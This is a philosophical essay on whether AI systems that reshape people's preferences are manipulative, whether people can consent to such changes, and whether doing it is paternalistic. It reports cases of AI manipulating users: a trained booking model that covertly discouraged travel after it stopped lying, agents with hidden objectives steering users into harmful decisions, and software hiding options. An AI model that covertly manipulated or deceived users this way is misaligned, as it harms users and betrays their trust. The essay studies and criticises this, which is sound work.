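These four dimensions help describe the ticket-booking model that Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to put users off travelling by asking about the weather. The model clearly had an incentive to do this. There is some evidence of intent in the broad sense, since the model found this tactic after it had stopped lying. The tactic was also covert, because a traveller would take the question for concern about the weather. Whether it would harm a real traveller depends on how much she wanted to go.

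AI systems don't seem to need specific instructions to manipulate people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a study by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered users toward harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. However, someone had given the agents those objectives, so the study doesn't show that manipulation can arise without any human intention behind it.

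It may not matter much to Ann whether we call the software manipulative. If it hides the mountain hotels, she has the same false belief that Leo would have given her and the same reason to complain. The software's lack of intention matters mostly for blame. We can't blame the software, but the company can be at fault for using trial and error without checking what it had selected.

### Permissible and legitimate changes

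People welcome some changes in what they want, so a system that avoided every such change would serve them badly. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from outright manipulation. In their view, the difference depends partly on how people want their preferences to change. They think people have strong reason to want changes that involve no manipulation, are made with their best interests in mind and help them toward their goals.

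This would be circular as a definition, since it explains permissible change partly by the absence of manipulation. It also requires us to know what is in Ann's best interests. If the sea is better for her than the mountains, Leo's forecast and perhaps even his pictures would pass that part of the test. Many theorists identify a person's interests with what she would want after calm and informed reflection, but some people think their true preferences emerge when they are excited or moved. Franklin and colleagues try not to impose an answer from outside. In their view, Ann's own higher-order preferences help decide which kind of reflection counts.

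In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) illustrate why people's preferences about their own preferences matter. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. He would welcome a recommender that gave him a taste for them. Someone else might be glad to dislike mushrooms and resent the same change. A method that only penalises a system for shifting people's tastes away from their natural course can't distinguish these cases, but asking both people could.

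This test can be applied without deciding whether it is good to like mushrooms. But if people's higher-order preferences are faulty, its results will be too. The wife in Friedman's example, who has learned to want to be obedient, would welcome a system that made her enjoy washing the dishes. Anyone who objects must claim either that obedience isn't worth wanting or that her upbringing was unjust. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that respecting some higher-order preferences may be ethically unacceptable. And, as Ashton and Franklin admit, a recommender could change people's higher-order preferences first, as in Zinke's argument.

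On another view, a change in someone's values is legitimate to the extent that she determined it herself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Only the process matters, so the change can be legitimate whatever she ends up valuing, just as an election can be legitimate whoever wins.

Suppose Ann suspects that she is missing something about the sea. She spends several weekends there and gradually comes to love it, though she could have given up at any point. Suppose instead that she joins a sea-worshipping group that cuts her off from her friends and keeps her awake until she shares its devotion. The first change is legitimate and the second isn't, although she loves the sea equally in both. If a video feed gradually interests her in the sea, that change is somewhere in between. She never set out to like the sea, and the company running the feed profits, but she can close the app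 unless the feed has made that difficult.

This comes closer to neutrality, because we don't have to decide whether loving the sea is good. But it is less neutral when we apply it to children. A small child doesn't choose to learn that hitting people is wrong, and can't stop her parents from teaching her. The natural defence of her parents is that the lesson is a good one, but the approach was meant to avoid that kind of judgement. A better defence is that she will be able to judge the lesson for herself when she is older, but this would also excuse parents who taught her something foolish, provided that she could later reject it.

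Neutrality also has a price. Suppose a system could secretly make violent men gentle. They would not have determined the change, so it would be illegitimate, however many people it protected. A defender of the approach could accept this and say that the change was illegitimate but justified. Then legitimacy is only one consideration, and to weigh it against the others we must say how good it is to be gentle. (Some changes that people choose can't be stopped once they start, such as those that come with having a child. Whether agreeing beforehand makes up for this is a question about consent.)

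A further difficulty is that every test that mentions weaknesses or reasons requires us to decide what a sensible person would take into account, even if we don't have to decide which choice is best. Suppose Ann is choosing between a holiday in the mountains and one by the sea, and Leo reminds her that her ill mother would love a postcard from the sea. He is giving her a reason if her mother's pleasure is worth caring about in choosing a holiday, and exploiting a weakness if it is not.

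### The European prohibition

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain practices. Franklin and colleagues quote from the 2021 draft, which would have banned AI systems that use "subliminal techniques" to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes someone "physical or psychological harm". The draft isn't the law now in force, but its three conditions are a useful contrast with the philosophers' accounts.

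If software used Leo's methods, the draft would probably not cover any of them, because a pleasant week by the sea does Ann no physical or psychological harm. If the holiday cost her too much, that would not count either, because the loss is financial.

Suppose the holiday did harm Ann, perhaps because she has a skin condition that strong sun makes worse. Most of the methods still wouldn't meet the draft's condition. She sees the forecast, the pictures, the ticked box and the compliment, so none of them is subliminal in the ordinary sense, even if she doesn't notice how the pictures affect her. The filtering comes closer, because she can't see what is missing, but leaving out a hotel isn't the same as sending her a subliminal message. The drug would work without her awareness, but it is doubtful that it counts as a technique of an AI system. The condition also requires a change in behaviour,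 so a system that made Ann pine for the sea without changing anything she did would not meet it.

By 2023 the discussion had moved to techniques that are "purposefully" manipulative, which needn't be subliminal. These could include flattery and filtering, but much depends on whose purpose counts. If it has to be the company's, a company is safer the less it knows about what its software has learned. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) avoids this result by using the same broad notion of intent as Carroll and colleagues. Under that notion, software acts purposefully if its influence on people forms a systematic pattern that brings about some outcome, rather than occurring by chance. The paper treats covertness as a good sign of manipulation, but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

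Other areas of law differ on whether intent is required. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American laws against deceptive trading don't require intent, but courts treat proof of it as important evidence. Personalised software can also make deception harder to prove. A court can look at a poster and ask how a reasonable person would have understood it. But if every customer sees a different page, the company may be unable to recover what it showed to any one of them, and Ann may have no way to prove which hotels were missing from hers.

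## Can people consent to having their preferences changed?

Ann would have much less to complain about if she had asked Leo to do what he did. Suppose she is tired of arguing with Ben about holidays and would like to love the sea as he does. Leo offers her a three-month programme of pictures, music and stories, in which software keeps choosing whatever makes her fonder of beaches. A patient's consent makes surgery different from assault, and Ann's consent might make a similar difference.

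In medicine, consent usually counts as valid if the patient understands what the doctor proposes, is competent to decide, decides without coercion or deception, and can change her mind. Each condition works less well when Ann is agreeing to a change in what she wants, even though she may seem to meet them all easily.

### Four conditions under strain

Leo can tell Ann that she will come to love the sea, but he can't tell her everything else that will change, such as whether she will care less about the friends she climbs with. He also can't describe the method exactly without weakening it. If she knows that the photograph beside a recipe is there to make her like beaches, she may start studying the photographs and feel nothing. Doctors who run trials with placebos have a similar problem, and they usually tell patients that some of them will get a dummy pill without saying who. Ann could agree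 to three months of pictures without knowing which ones. Her agreement is enough if the details wouldn't matter to her, but not if they would make her refuse. She might refuse, for example, if she knew that the stories worked by making her afraid of heights.

Ann also has to remain competent after she agrees, because she is supposed to be able to stop the programme. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), distinguishes the ability to handle the information needed for a particular decision from a more general capacity to make decisions that fit a life organised around one's convictions. A programme that made Ann agree to whatever Leo suggested might leave her able to compare hotel prices and still destroy the general capacity, in which case any consent she gave afterwards would be meaningless.

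Ben could make Ann's agreement involuntary by threatening her. Leo could do it more subtly by having his software spend a month making her comfortable with the idea of being changed before asking her. This is Zinke's strategy of changing higher-order preferences first, applied to consent. We can require that whoever wants Ann's consent has done nothing to produce it except tell her relevant truths, though we can't require that nobody has ever influenced her attitude to such programmes.

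The power to withdraw is the hardest condition to preserve. People who feel ill in a drug trial will want to leave, so if someone stays, that is some evidence that she is all right. But after six weeks of Leo's programme, Ann likes the sea more and has less reason to stop, whether or not the programme is good for her. Her right to leave therefore protects her well in the first few days and less and less after that. Leaving doesn't restore her old tastes either. She could give the right to stop the programme to her sister, whose tastes nobody is changing, but then her sister might have to use it against Ann's wishes.

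### Promises to an earlier self

In a case of Parfit's, a young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He explains, "I regard my ideals as essential to me" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises*, 2016). Years later he has become conservative, and he asks her to revoke the document.

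Parfit thinks the wife should keep the promise she made to her husband when he was young, even though he now asks her to break it. This is puzzling, as Richard Pettigrew explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), because someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. Parfit argues that the older man can't release her because he is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the one who received the promise.

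This explanation may prove too much. If the older man is somebody else, it is hard to see what entitled the younger one to give away his land. Likewise, if loving the sea would make Ann a different person, she has agreed to something that will happen to somebody else. Dworkin acknowledges that his own account must assume that a person's earlier and later stages belong to one life, since otherwise the earlier person's control over the later one would be paternalism rather than autonomy. So the more completely a change would replace someone, the less her earlier consent can justify it.

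Our sympathy for the peasants may also affect our view of the case. Suppose a young landlord makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away, then decides at fifty that the peasants deserve it. Far fewer people would want her to hold him to his earlier wishes.

### Ulysses and the Jehovah's Witness

Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas when he heard the Sirens. Some people with bipolar disorder make similar arrangements for their manic episodes. Doctors can usually admit them against their will only if there is a risk of significant harm to their health, but Ruhr-Universität Bochum reports that by then patients have often done themselves social or financial damage. In a self-binding directive, someone who is well can ask for involuntary admission if, say, her partner notices signs she has listed.

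These directives are attractive because the person will probably recover and be able to judge what the doctors did. *Ulysses revisited* (2024) defines Ulysses contracts as covering a temporary loss of competence. Ann's love of the sea, however, is meant to last, and it will leave her as competent as she was before. A closer parallel to her case is what *Ulysses Arrangements in Psychiatric Treatment* calls a "competence-insensitive" arrangement, which would override even a competent change of mind.

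Dworkin gives a good reason to be wary of such arrangements. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one, and who then begs for one when he needs blood to survive. If he is still competent, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow, because his plea is a fresh exercise of his autonomy. But if the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him, and he would be appalled on recovering, Dworkin thinks giving him blood would violate his autonomy, because he did not change his mind while he was competent.

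Suppose Ann tells Leo to ignore her if she asks to stop, and after two weeks she does ask. By Dworkin's reasoning, Leo should stop. But by the same reasoning, Ann still has authority after she finishes the programme and loves the sea, so nobody may change her back against her will just because she used to love the mountains. This is true even if Leo changed her without permission, but it doesn't excuse him. Dworkin values autonomy because it allows us to lead our lives "rather than being led along them", and if Leo acted without permission, he was leading Ann.

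### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

Dworkin developed this account to decide when doctors should follow instructions that people leave in case they develop dementia. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* retells his best-known example, in which a woman called Margo has dementia and is always cheerful. Suppose she once asked doctors not to prolong her life if she developed dementia, and she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. Dworkin thinks ignoring her instructions would be crueller than following them.

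He considers two reasons for respecting people's choices. The first is that people usually know their own interests best. This gives little support to Margo's instructions, because people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in. He prefers the second reason, that autonomy lets each person shape a whole life according to her own convictions. Margo's wish not to end her life with dementia is a judgement of this kind, and she can no longer form another to replace it.

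In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the law professor Rebecca Dresser argued against Dworkin that doctors should sometimes disregard advance instructions to hasten death when patients can still enjoy their lives. She gives further reasons in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018). Patients often adapt to a life very different from the one they used to value. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how much illness and injury would reduce their well-being. By the time the instructions apply, a patient may have forgotten the values behind them, and her words and behaviour may express different values.

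The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between these two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. Someone with moderate Alzheimer's disease may still value her family even when she is too confused to run her own life. Jaworska thinks the patient's current values should have authority over decisions about her care, and that others should help her act on them. This seems right, because a patient who forgets how to reach her daughter can still care about her.

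All three discuss people who have lost some mental capacity. Dworkin gives Margo's earlier self authority only because her later self can no longer exercise autonomy, which isn't true of Ann. Dresser's evidence about bad predictions is more relevant, because if people overestimate how bad a changed life would be, Ann might refuse Leo's programme out of groundless fear. That is a reason to tell her how other people have found the programme, but not to ignore her refusal. Dementia changes people whether or not they agree, whereas Leo can leave Ann as she is.

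### What nobody can know beforehand

Some changes may be impossible to understand until they have happened. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, L. A. Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. The many vampires you have interviewed are all delighted with their new lives. A friend who has become one says that you can't understand the value of being a vampire until you are one, but that he knows you well and is sure you will be happy.

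Paul calls an experience transformative if it both teaches you something you could learn only by having it and changes what you fundamentally care about. Her main real-life example is becoming a parent. You can't decide whether to have a child by comparing what your life would be like with and without one, because you don't know what being a parent would be like or what you would be like as a parent. Friends can describe their own experience, but they can't tell you what yours would be. The advice of the vampires in her thought experiment has a further fault, because Dracula's bite may have changed what they want as well as taught them what being a vampire is like.

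It seems that a person can validly consent to a change if she understands roughly what will happen and realises how much she can't foresee. If she had to know what the change would be like, nobody could consent to becoming a parent. But because she can't foresee everything, it matters more who is offering the change and what they gain from it, whether that is Dracula gaining a follower or a company gaining a customer for its popular AI companion. Both can produce thousands of contented people to recommend the change, but the change was designed partly to make them contented. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) asks whether it is wrong to cause someone else to have a transformative experience. The person's consent surely makes doing so easier to justify, but that consent can't be as well informed as consent to an ordinary purchase.

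Coming to love the sea probably isn't transformative for Ann, because she already knows what it is like to love a landscape, but losing all interest in romantic love might be.

### Weighing one's past, present and future selves

Even if Ann knew exactly how she would change, she would still have to decide which preferences to use in judging the change. Pettigrew's answer is to use all of them. He treats a person as something like a company whose members are her past, present and future selves. Her present self is in charge, but should choose the option with the highest weighted average of all their valuations. (Where outcomes are uncertain, she uses the probabilities she now believes.)

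One of his examples is Aneri, who has to choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She now values police work at 3 and conservation work at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and will value police work at 10. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay the same. To keep things simple, suppose her past self gets no weight and her present self gets a weight of *a*, which leaves 1 − *a* for her future self. Then police work is worth

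3*a* + 10(1 − *a*)

and conservation work is worth 5, whatever the weights.

| Weight of present self | Weight of future self | Police | Conservation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.7 | 5 | conservation |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 5 | conservation |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 5.8 | 5 | police |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.5 | 5 | police |

The two careers are equally good when Aneri's present self has a weight of 5/7. The police and Aneri's character are the same in the second and third rows. She changes careers because 0.15 of the weight has moved from one self to the other.

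The numbers have to be on the same scale, as in any comparison of old preferences with new ones. The weights also need justification. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of one's memories and beliefs, to past selves who made sacrifices from which one benefits, and to selves whose relevant values are close to one's present ones. He includes the last group partly because we disapprove of people who "sell out" by dropping their values for ones that are easier to satisfy.

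This also gives some protection against systems that make new preferences very strong. If Aneri's future self would value police work at 100 instead of 10, that self would need a weight of only about 0.02 to make police work the better choice. But that self would be much further from her present values, so its weight should be lower. Whether this keeps her out of the police depends on how quickly the weight falls with distance, and people could reasonably disagree about that.

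Pettigrew's proposal is a guide to making one's own decisions. If a system set the weights, it could choose Aneri's career for her while appearing to respect all her selves. Even if the average clearly favours a change, she may refuse it, just as a patient may refuse an operation she has good reason to have.

### Approval afterwards

Even if Ann tells Leo afterwards that she doesn't mind, that is a weak reason for him not to have asked her in advance. Pettigrew shows why "I'll be glad I did it" is a poor argument, even when nobody is manipulating anyone. In one of his examples, Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there will be no risk. Whichever child she has, she will love it and be sincerely glad that she had that child rather than another, but this gives her no good reason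 not to wait.

A person can even be glad of the worse option and not the better one. Pettigrew imagines two pills. With the first, a diner loves lemon sorbet and loves chocolate ice cream slightly more. With the second, he hates sorbet and hates ice cream slightly less. The first menu pairs the first pill with sorbet, and the second pairs the second pill with ice cream. He values his dessert at, say, 8 on the first menu and −9 on the second. On the first he would rather have had the ice cream, and on the second he is glad not to have got the sorbet. But the first menu is obviously better. His approval depends on how the two desserts compare under one pill, but to choose a menu he needs to compare eating sorbet after the first pill with eating ice cream after the second.

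Later disapproval isn't decisive either. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if he marries, and being married if he doesn't. He will disapprove of either choice, so he can't decide between them by avoiding the one he will disapprove of.

Approval is even weaker evidence when the change itself produces it. Suppose a company changes the preferences of 1,000 people without asking them, and 950 later say they are pleased. If the method makes 95 per cent of people pleased whether or not it has helped them, the survey is no evidence of whether it helped. The 50 complaints deserve more attention, because those people objected even though the method tends to make people approve.

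Ann's approval would be better evidence if the programme changed only her taste in holidays and left her free to resent the way it was done. She might love the sea and still be angry with Leo. If she wasn't angry, even after learning exactly what he had done, that would count for something. But it wouldn't mean that she had given him permission. A neighbour who paints your house while you are away had no right to do it, even if you like the colour. (Whether her approval shows that Leo made her better off "as judged by herself" is a question about paternalism.)

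### Consent that nobody gave

Leo might say instead that Ann would have agreed if he had asked her. Doctors sometimes reason this way. When a patient can't decide, the person deciding for her often tries to work out what she would have chosen, which lawyers call substituted judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual view is that this should take priority over any general assessment of her interests, but only if she was once able to make such decisions. Substituted judgement is a way of respecting a patient's autonomy when nobody can ask her, but Leo could have asked Ann.

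If he is sure that Ann would say yes, he loses little by asking. If he thinks she would refuse but would agree after calm reflection, he is using consent she never gave to override the refusal he expects. He also can't decide what counts as calm reflection for her, since that depends partly, as Franklin and colleagues argue, on her own higher-order preferences. And if the Ann he imagines reflecting already loves the sea, her hypothetical consent is only the approval she would give after the change.

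Relying on hypothetical consent is more reasonable when a change is too small to be worth asking about. A friend who knows that Ann likes new music can play her some without asking whether she minds coming to like it.

Companies usually rely on a third substitute, the user's acceptance of their terms of service. Ann may have clicked "I agree" six years ago on a document that allowed a company to "personalise her experience". She probably didn't read it. If she had, she would have learned something about her data but nothing about what she might come to want. The company may have replaced its software several times since then. And if all her friends use the service, she can't refuse the terms without losing touch with them.

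A company needs special permission from its users to run a programme designed to change a particular taste, and their general agreement to use the service doesn't provide it. The company could object that newspapers also influence their readers, and nobody signs a form before reading one. But newspapers do this through open argument and ordinary entertainment, which don't require special permission.

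Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict how a film would change a user's preferences, it could ask for her consent before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's content but not about how it will affect them. They also suggest that the recommender could tell users what it thinks they like, so that someone wrongly labelled a fan of 1970s musicals could correct it. Both ideas seem useful for large changes, but if the software asked before every song, people would soon agree without reading the question.

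### Whose consent settles a conflict?

Ann's programme would also benefit her husband, Ben, who would get his seaside holiday. His agreement can't replace hers, because Leo proposes to change her taste, not his. She also doesn't need his permission to come to love the sea, just as she wouldn't need it to take up chess.

But Ben may have a claim to know. If Ann tells him only that she has changed her mind, he will think she grew to like the sea on her own, and he may never realise that she gave something up for him. He might have preferred to take turns. He might also feel, as Dan would about a woman whom a system had made to love him, that enthusiasm produced by Leo's software isn't quite what he was hoping for.

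Other people can have strong claims against a preference change that someone has consented to. Suppose a company can't build a dam if at least half of the hundred households in a valley object, and all of them do. It offers each household a programme that will make the family happy to live in town. Sixty accept. The other forty refuse and still want to stay, but they can no longer stop the dam. If their neighbours had changed their minds after hearing good arguments, the forty would have to accept the result. Here, though, the company has used the sixty households' consent to get around the forty's refusal, much as if it had bought votes. The sixty can consent only to a change in their own attachment to the valley, so their consent doesn't justify the loss of their neighbours' homes.

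It is harder to say whether Ann's agreement counts if refusing would leave her and Ben still arguing. Having only bad alternatives doesn't make consent invalid, since someone who will die without an operation can still validly agree to it. But what the alternative is and who chose it matter a great deal.

The earlier figures show this. A seaside holiday is worth 4 to Ann by her present preferences and would be worth 10 by her changed ones, and the change itself costs her 1. If she uses Pettigrew's method and gives her future self a weight of *w*, then changing and going to the sea is worth

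4(1 − *w*) + 10*w* − 1 = 3 + 6*w*

| What happens if Ann refuses | Value to her | Changing is better if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|
| They take turns | 7 on average | 2/3 |
| They go to the sea anyway | 4 | 1/6 |
| They have no holiday | 0 | 0 (always better) |

If refusing means taking turns, Ann should agree to the change only if her future preferences count for at least twice as much as her present ones, but if refusing means no holiday, she should agree however the two are weighted. So anyone who can rule out taking turns, whether Ben or a system optimising for a quick settlement, can get her consent without saying anything false or openly threatening her.

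Her agreement should therefore count only if refusing would leave her with a fair alternative, or at least one that nobody made worse to persuade her. The mediator's coast with high cliffs should be one of the options if it exists. Someone should also ask Ben the same question, with the same consequences if he refuses. If he refuses too, the couple will have to take turns or go on arguing. That may be tiresome, but it has to remain a possible outcome if both are free to refuse.

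### Specific, staged and reversible

The best argument for letting people consent to redirection is that some of them want it for good reasons. Someone who dislikes mushrooms may wish he liked them, and Ann might be tired of quarrelling and not mind the sea. Forbidding the programme would also fail to respect what they want, so improving the consent makes more sense.

Consent to a change in preferences should be specific. Ann can agree to become fonder of the sea without agreeing to become less fond of the mountains, or of the people she climbs with. She should know what kind of method Leo will use and who is paying him. If the software could work faster by making her afraid of heights, it should have to get her consent again before doing so.

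Consent should also come in stages. Ann could agree to two weeks, then spend some days without any pictures before deciding whether to continue. Someone who gains nothing from her answer should ask her. Even with stages, small changes can add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out that love can transform people little by little, though neither smiling at someone nor having coffee with them is transformative. Ann could similarly accept a series of small changes and end up with preferences she would have refused at the start. To guard against this, she could write down beforehand what would be too much, such as no longer wanting to see her climbing friends. If she reached that point, Leo would have to stop and show her what she had written. She could still decide to go on, since she is competent, but she would have to do so deliberately.

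Finally, the change should be reversible where possible. Paul observes that if an experience is easy to undo, we can try it and see. But this won't work if the experience removes the wish to undo it. It would be better for the change to wear off unless Ann renews it. Suppose she could love the sea for one month and then return to her old tastes, with a clear memory of the month. She would then know something of what it was like, and would no longer have to rely on the testimony of people whose tastes were still altered. If she chose to love the sea again, her choice would be much better evidence than anything she said during the month.

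However, the Ann who loves the sea may not want the month to end. She is competent, and Dworkin's reasoning would give her a say. If she begs Leo to extend the programme, he will have to let her lose something she now loves, because she asked him to before she loved it. This loss is real but fairly small, since her love of the sea is only a month old and she can have it back soon afterwards if she still wants it. The longer the trial lasts, the more she will lose when it ends, so the first one should be short.

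## Is steering people toward other satisfactions paternalistic, and what is wrong with that?

Suppose Leo no longer earns a bonus when Ann goes to the sea. He just thinks she would be happier there. She comes back from the mountains every year with a sore back, and he has decided she is too stubborn to try anything else. So he secretly puts pictures of beaches beside everything she reads. Ann can't accuse him of greed, but she can still object that what she wants is none of his business.

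The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, by Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin), gives three conditions for calling an act paternalistic. Leo must interfere with Ann's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he believes it will be good for her. He meets the last two. Ann hasn't refused the pictures, but she can't have consented to something she doesn't know is happening.

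Gerald Dworkin calls the first condition the trickiest. He isn't sure that a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who might kill himself limits his liberty or autonomy. Leo's case is similar, because Ann can still book any holiday she likes. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more widely, to include interference with how someone makes decisions. This definition fits redirection better, because Leo has left Ann's options alone but changed the wants she will use to choose among them.

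### For Ann's sake or for Ben's

The third condition depends on why somebody steers Ann, and in the honeymoon example that reason can easily shift. The mountains are worth 10 to her as she is. If a system makes her love the sea, the sea will be worth 10 to her, less 1 for the change. If the couple haven't yet chosen, she could get 10 without changing, so only Ben gains from changing her, and doing so isn't paternalistic. But if they have already booked the sea and can't cancel, Ann will get 4 if nobody changes her and 9 if somebody does, while Ben gets 10 either way. Showing her the same pictures of beaches would then be for her sake, and so paternalistic.

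Steering Ann to spare Ben needs a different justification, namely that he has some claim on her. John Stuart Mill held that we may interfere with people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and Ann doesn't harm Ben by preferring mountains. If it is his turn to choose, fairness may require her to go to the sea, but not to enjoy it.

Steering Ann for her own sake at least has a limit, because Leo would have to stop if it turned out to be bad for her. Steering her to please Ben has no such limit. A company may therefore prefer to call a change paternalistic when it is really for someone else's benefit. One way to check is to ask whether the company would have changed Ann if nobody else had gained.

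### What paternalists may correct

Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge. In the encyclopedia's version he speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist might stop him even if he knows.

Paternalists also disagree about whether they may correct people's ends or only their means. A man who jumps out of a window because he expects to float to the ground has made a mistake about means, and a paternalist about means would restrain him. Someone who jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous has made no mistake of fact, so only a paternalist about ends would restrain him for having the wrong values.

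If Ann goes to the mountains to rest her back and they make it worse, telling her so corrects a mistake about means. But if she loves the mountains and accepts the sore back, Leo is changing her ends by redirecting her. Redirection usually changes people's ends when it targets something they want for its own sake, but not when it targets a want that serves another, as when Ann wants an apple only because she is hungry.

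Soft paternalism gives redirection little support. The soft paternalist stops the man at the bridge to find out what he wants and knows, whereas Leo's method would make him stop wanting to reach the other side. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes Joel Feinberg's conclusion that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when it has to intervene temporarily to find out whether it is. How much soft paternalism permits therefore depends heavily on what counts as voluntary. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope argues that Feinberg stretched soft paternalism to justify what is really hard paternalism. A system could stretch it much further by treating every choice it predicts Ann will regret as nonvoluntary.

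### Does it matter if the system knows better?

The oldest objection to paternalism is that people know their own interests best. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill, and this objection is part of the first, utilitarian one. It can establish only a presumption against interfering, because other people sometimes do know better.

Software might quite often make better predictions than people do about what they will enjoy. Suppose that Ann correctly predicts which of two holidays she will enjoy more 6 times out of 10, and a system with her records does so 8 times out of 10. Mill's first argument then seems to favour the system. But the system may have got its score by making her more predictable, as Russell's click-maximising program does, so it should be tested on holidays where it hasn't influenced her tastes. If it does predict better, it can tell her what it predicts,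 so its greater accuracy is first of all a reason for it to advise her.

Mill's other argument is about the value of choosing. He wrote that a man's way of living is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is best in itself. Better predictions don't answer this argument. If living in one's own way is part of a good life, a system that chose Ann's tastes for her would take away some of the good it was trying to provide. That loss counts against the system but doesn't settle the matter, because most people would give up a little control over how they live to avoid a great deal of misery.

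Feinberg's objection is harder to outweigh. He thought that adults are sovereign over their own lives roughly as nations are sovereign over their territory. A country may not annex its neighbour just because it would govern it better, and even a small invasion violates the neighbour's sovereignty. On this view, the decision belongs to Ann however well the system predicts. And if she is sovereign over where she goes, she should also be sovereign over what she wants, since anyone who controls what she wants largely controls where she goes.

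This objection still stands, but it doesn't make clear where Ann's borders are. A friend who comes back from the sea full of enthusiasm may change what Ann wants without crossing them. We need an account of which influences do cross them, and the disputes about manipulation show how hard it is to give one. The comparison with nations also makes small violations seem too serious. If Leo showed Ann one picture of a beach to cheer her up, she might have a complaint, but only a minor one.

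A third objection is that paternalism is insulting. Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, notes that paternalists think they can decide more wisely than the people they act for. Jonathan Quong thinks paternalism is wrong because the paternalist acts on a low opinion of someone's ability to look after her own interests, and so fails to treat her as a free and equal person. Seana Shiffrin thinks the paternalist insults someone by substituting his judgement for hers, on a matter that is properly hers to decide, because he thinks his is better. On her account, he needn't be acting for the person's own good, so steering Ann to spare Ben could be insulting in the same way.

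Quong's version is weaker if the system predicts well. If everyone is bad at predicting their own enjoyment, a system that treats everyone accordingly doesn't rank Ann below anybody else, and it is no great insult to be worse than a computer at prediction. Shiffrin's version is less affected, because Ann can admit that the system predicts better and still object that it took over a decision that was hers. The company that lets the system decide for her has judged that it needn't ask her, even though the software itself has no opinion of her. Redirection may be more insulting than a ban in this respect, because a man whom the police stop at the bridge can argue with them, whereas the system leads Ann to agree.

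Akhlaghi's *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy* adds an objection about changes that affect a person's deepest values. Jill has a scholarship to a distant university, and her boyfriend Jack wants her to stay in their village. Akhlaghi argues that Jack can't justify interfering by appealing to her best interests or her expected happiness. She can't judge in advance what university will be like for her, as Paul argues about parenthood, and it is unclear whether the interests of her present or future self should count. He proposes that she has a right to decide for herself whether to find out who she will become. The right is stronger for university than for a first cheeseburger, and other considerations can outweigh it, as when someone wants to find out who he would become by going on a killing spree.

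Akhlaghi discusses people who prevent such choices, but a system that pushes Jill into a new life also makes the decision for her. An excellent predictor would weaken the part of his argument that relies on ignorance, but the question of which Jill's interests count and the value of making oneself would remain. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, reply that introducing a new right obscures what he has noticed. Perhaps it is enough to say that decisions matter more to people when they affect who they will become.

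### Nudges, bans and the inevitability of influence

The best-known defence of paternalism uses the example of a cafeteria manager, who has to put some food at eye level. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein extend this argument to every way of presenting options, which they call "choice architecture". They define a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any options or significantly changing economic incentives. Goldin (2015), in *Which Way to Nudge*, also writes that governments cannot avoid making decisions about choice architecture. By the same reasoning, Ann will see some hotel first anyway, so it may as well be one that is good for her.

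Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, says that nudging is paternalistic, but only mildly, and about means rather than ends. He compares it to a satellite navigation device, which can find a better route than the driver would but lets him choose the destination. He also gives the example of Edna, a professor who wants to join her university's pension scheme but never gets round to it. The university enrols her automatically, and she is glad. Gerald Dworkin doubts that such nudges are paternalistic at all. A warning on a cigarette packet, for example, interferes with nobody's liberty or autonomy, and he suggests that "benevolence" might be a better name for it.

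This defence works much better for Edna than for Ann. A navigation device that redirected people would change the driver's destination to a town with less traffic, then make him glad to be there. A holiday site has to list some hotel first, but, as with Leo's booking form, this doesn't justify every possible order. The site can ask Ann where she wants to go. Goldin reviews methods for choosing a default, including choosing the one that the fewest people opt out of. That may be sensible for pensions, but a default that changed people's tastes would do well on this measure just because fewer of them would then want to opt out.

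Secrecy isn't always necessary either. According to the encyclopedia, a study of end-of-life care found that a default worked just as well when people were told it had been chosen for its effect. But in another study, office workers paid for their coffee more often when researchers hung a picture of eyes above the pot, though most of them hadn't noticed the picture or hadn't connected it with payment. Leo's pictures are more like the eyes. If he could get the same result openly, he would have little excuse for hiding what he does.

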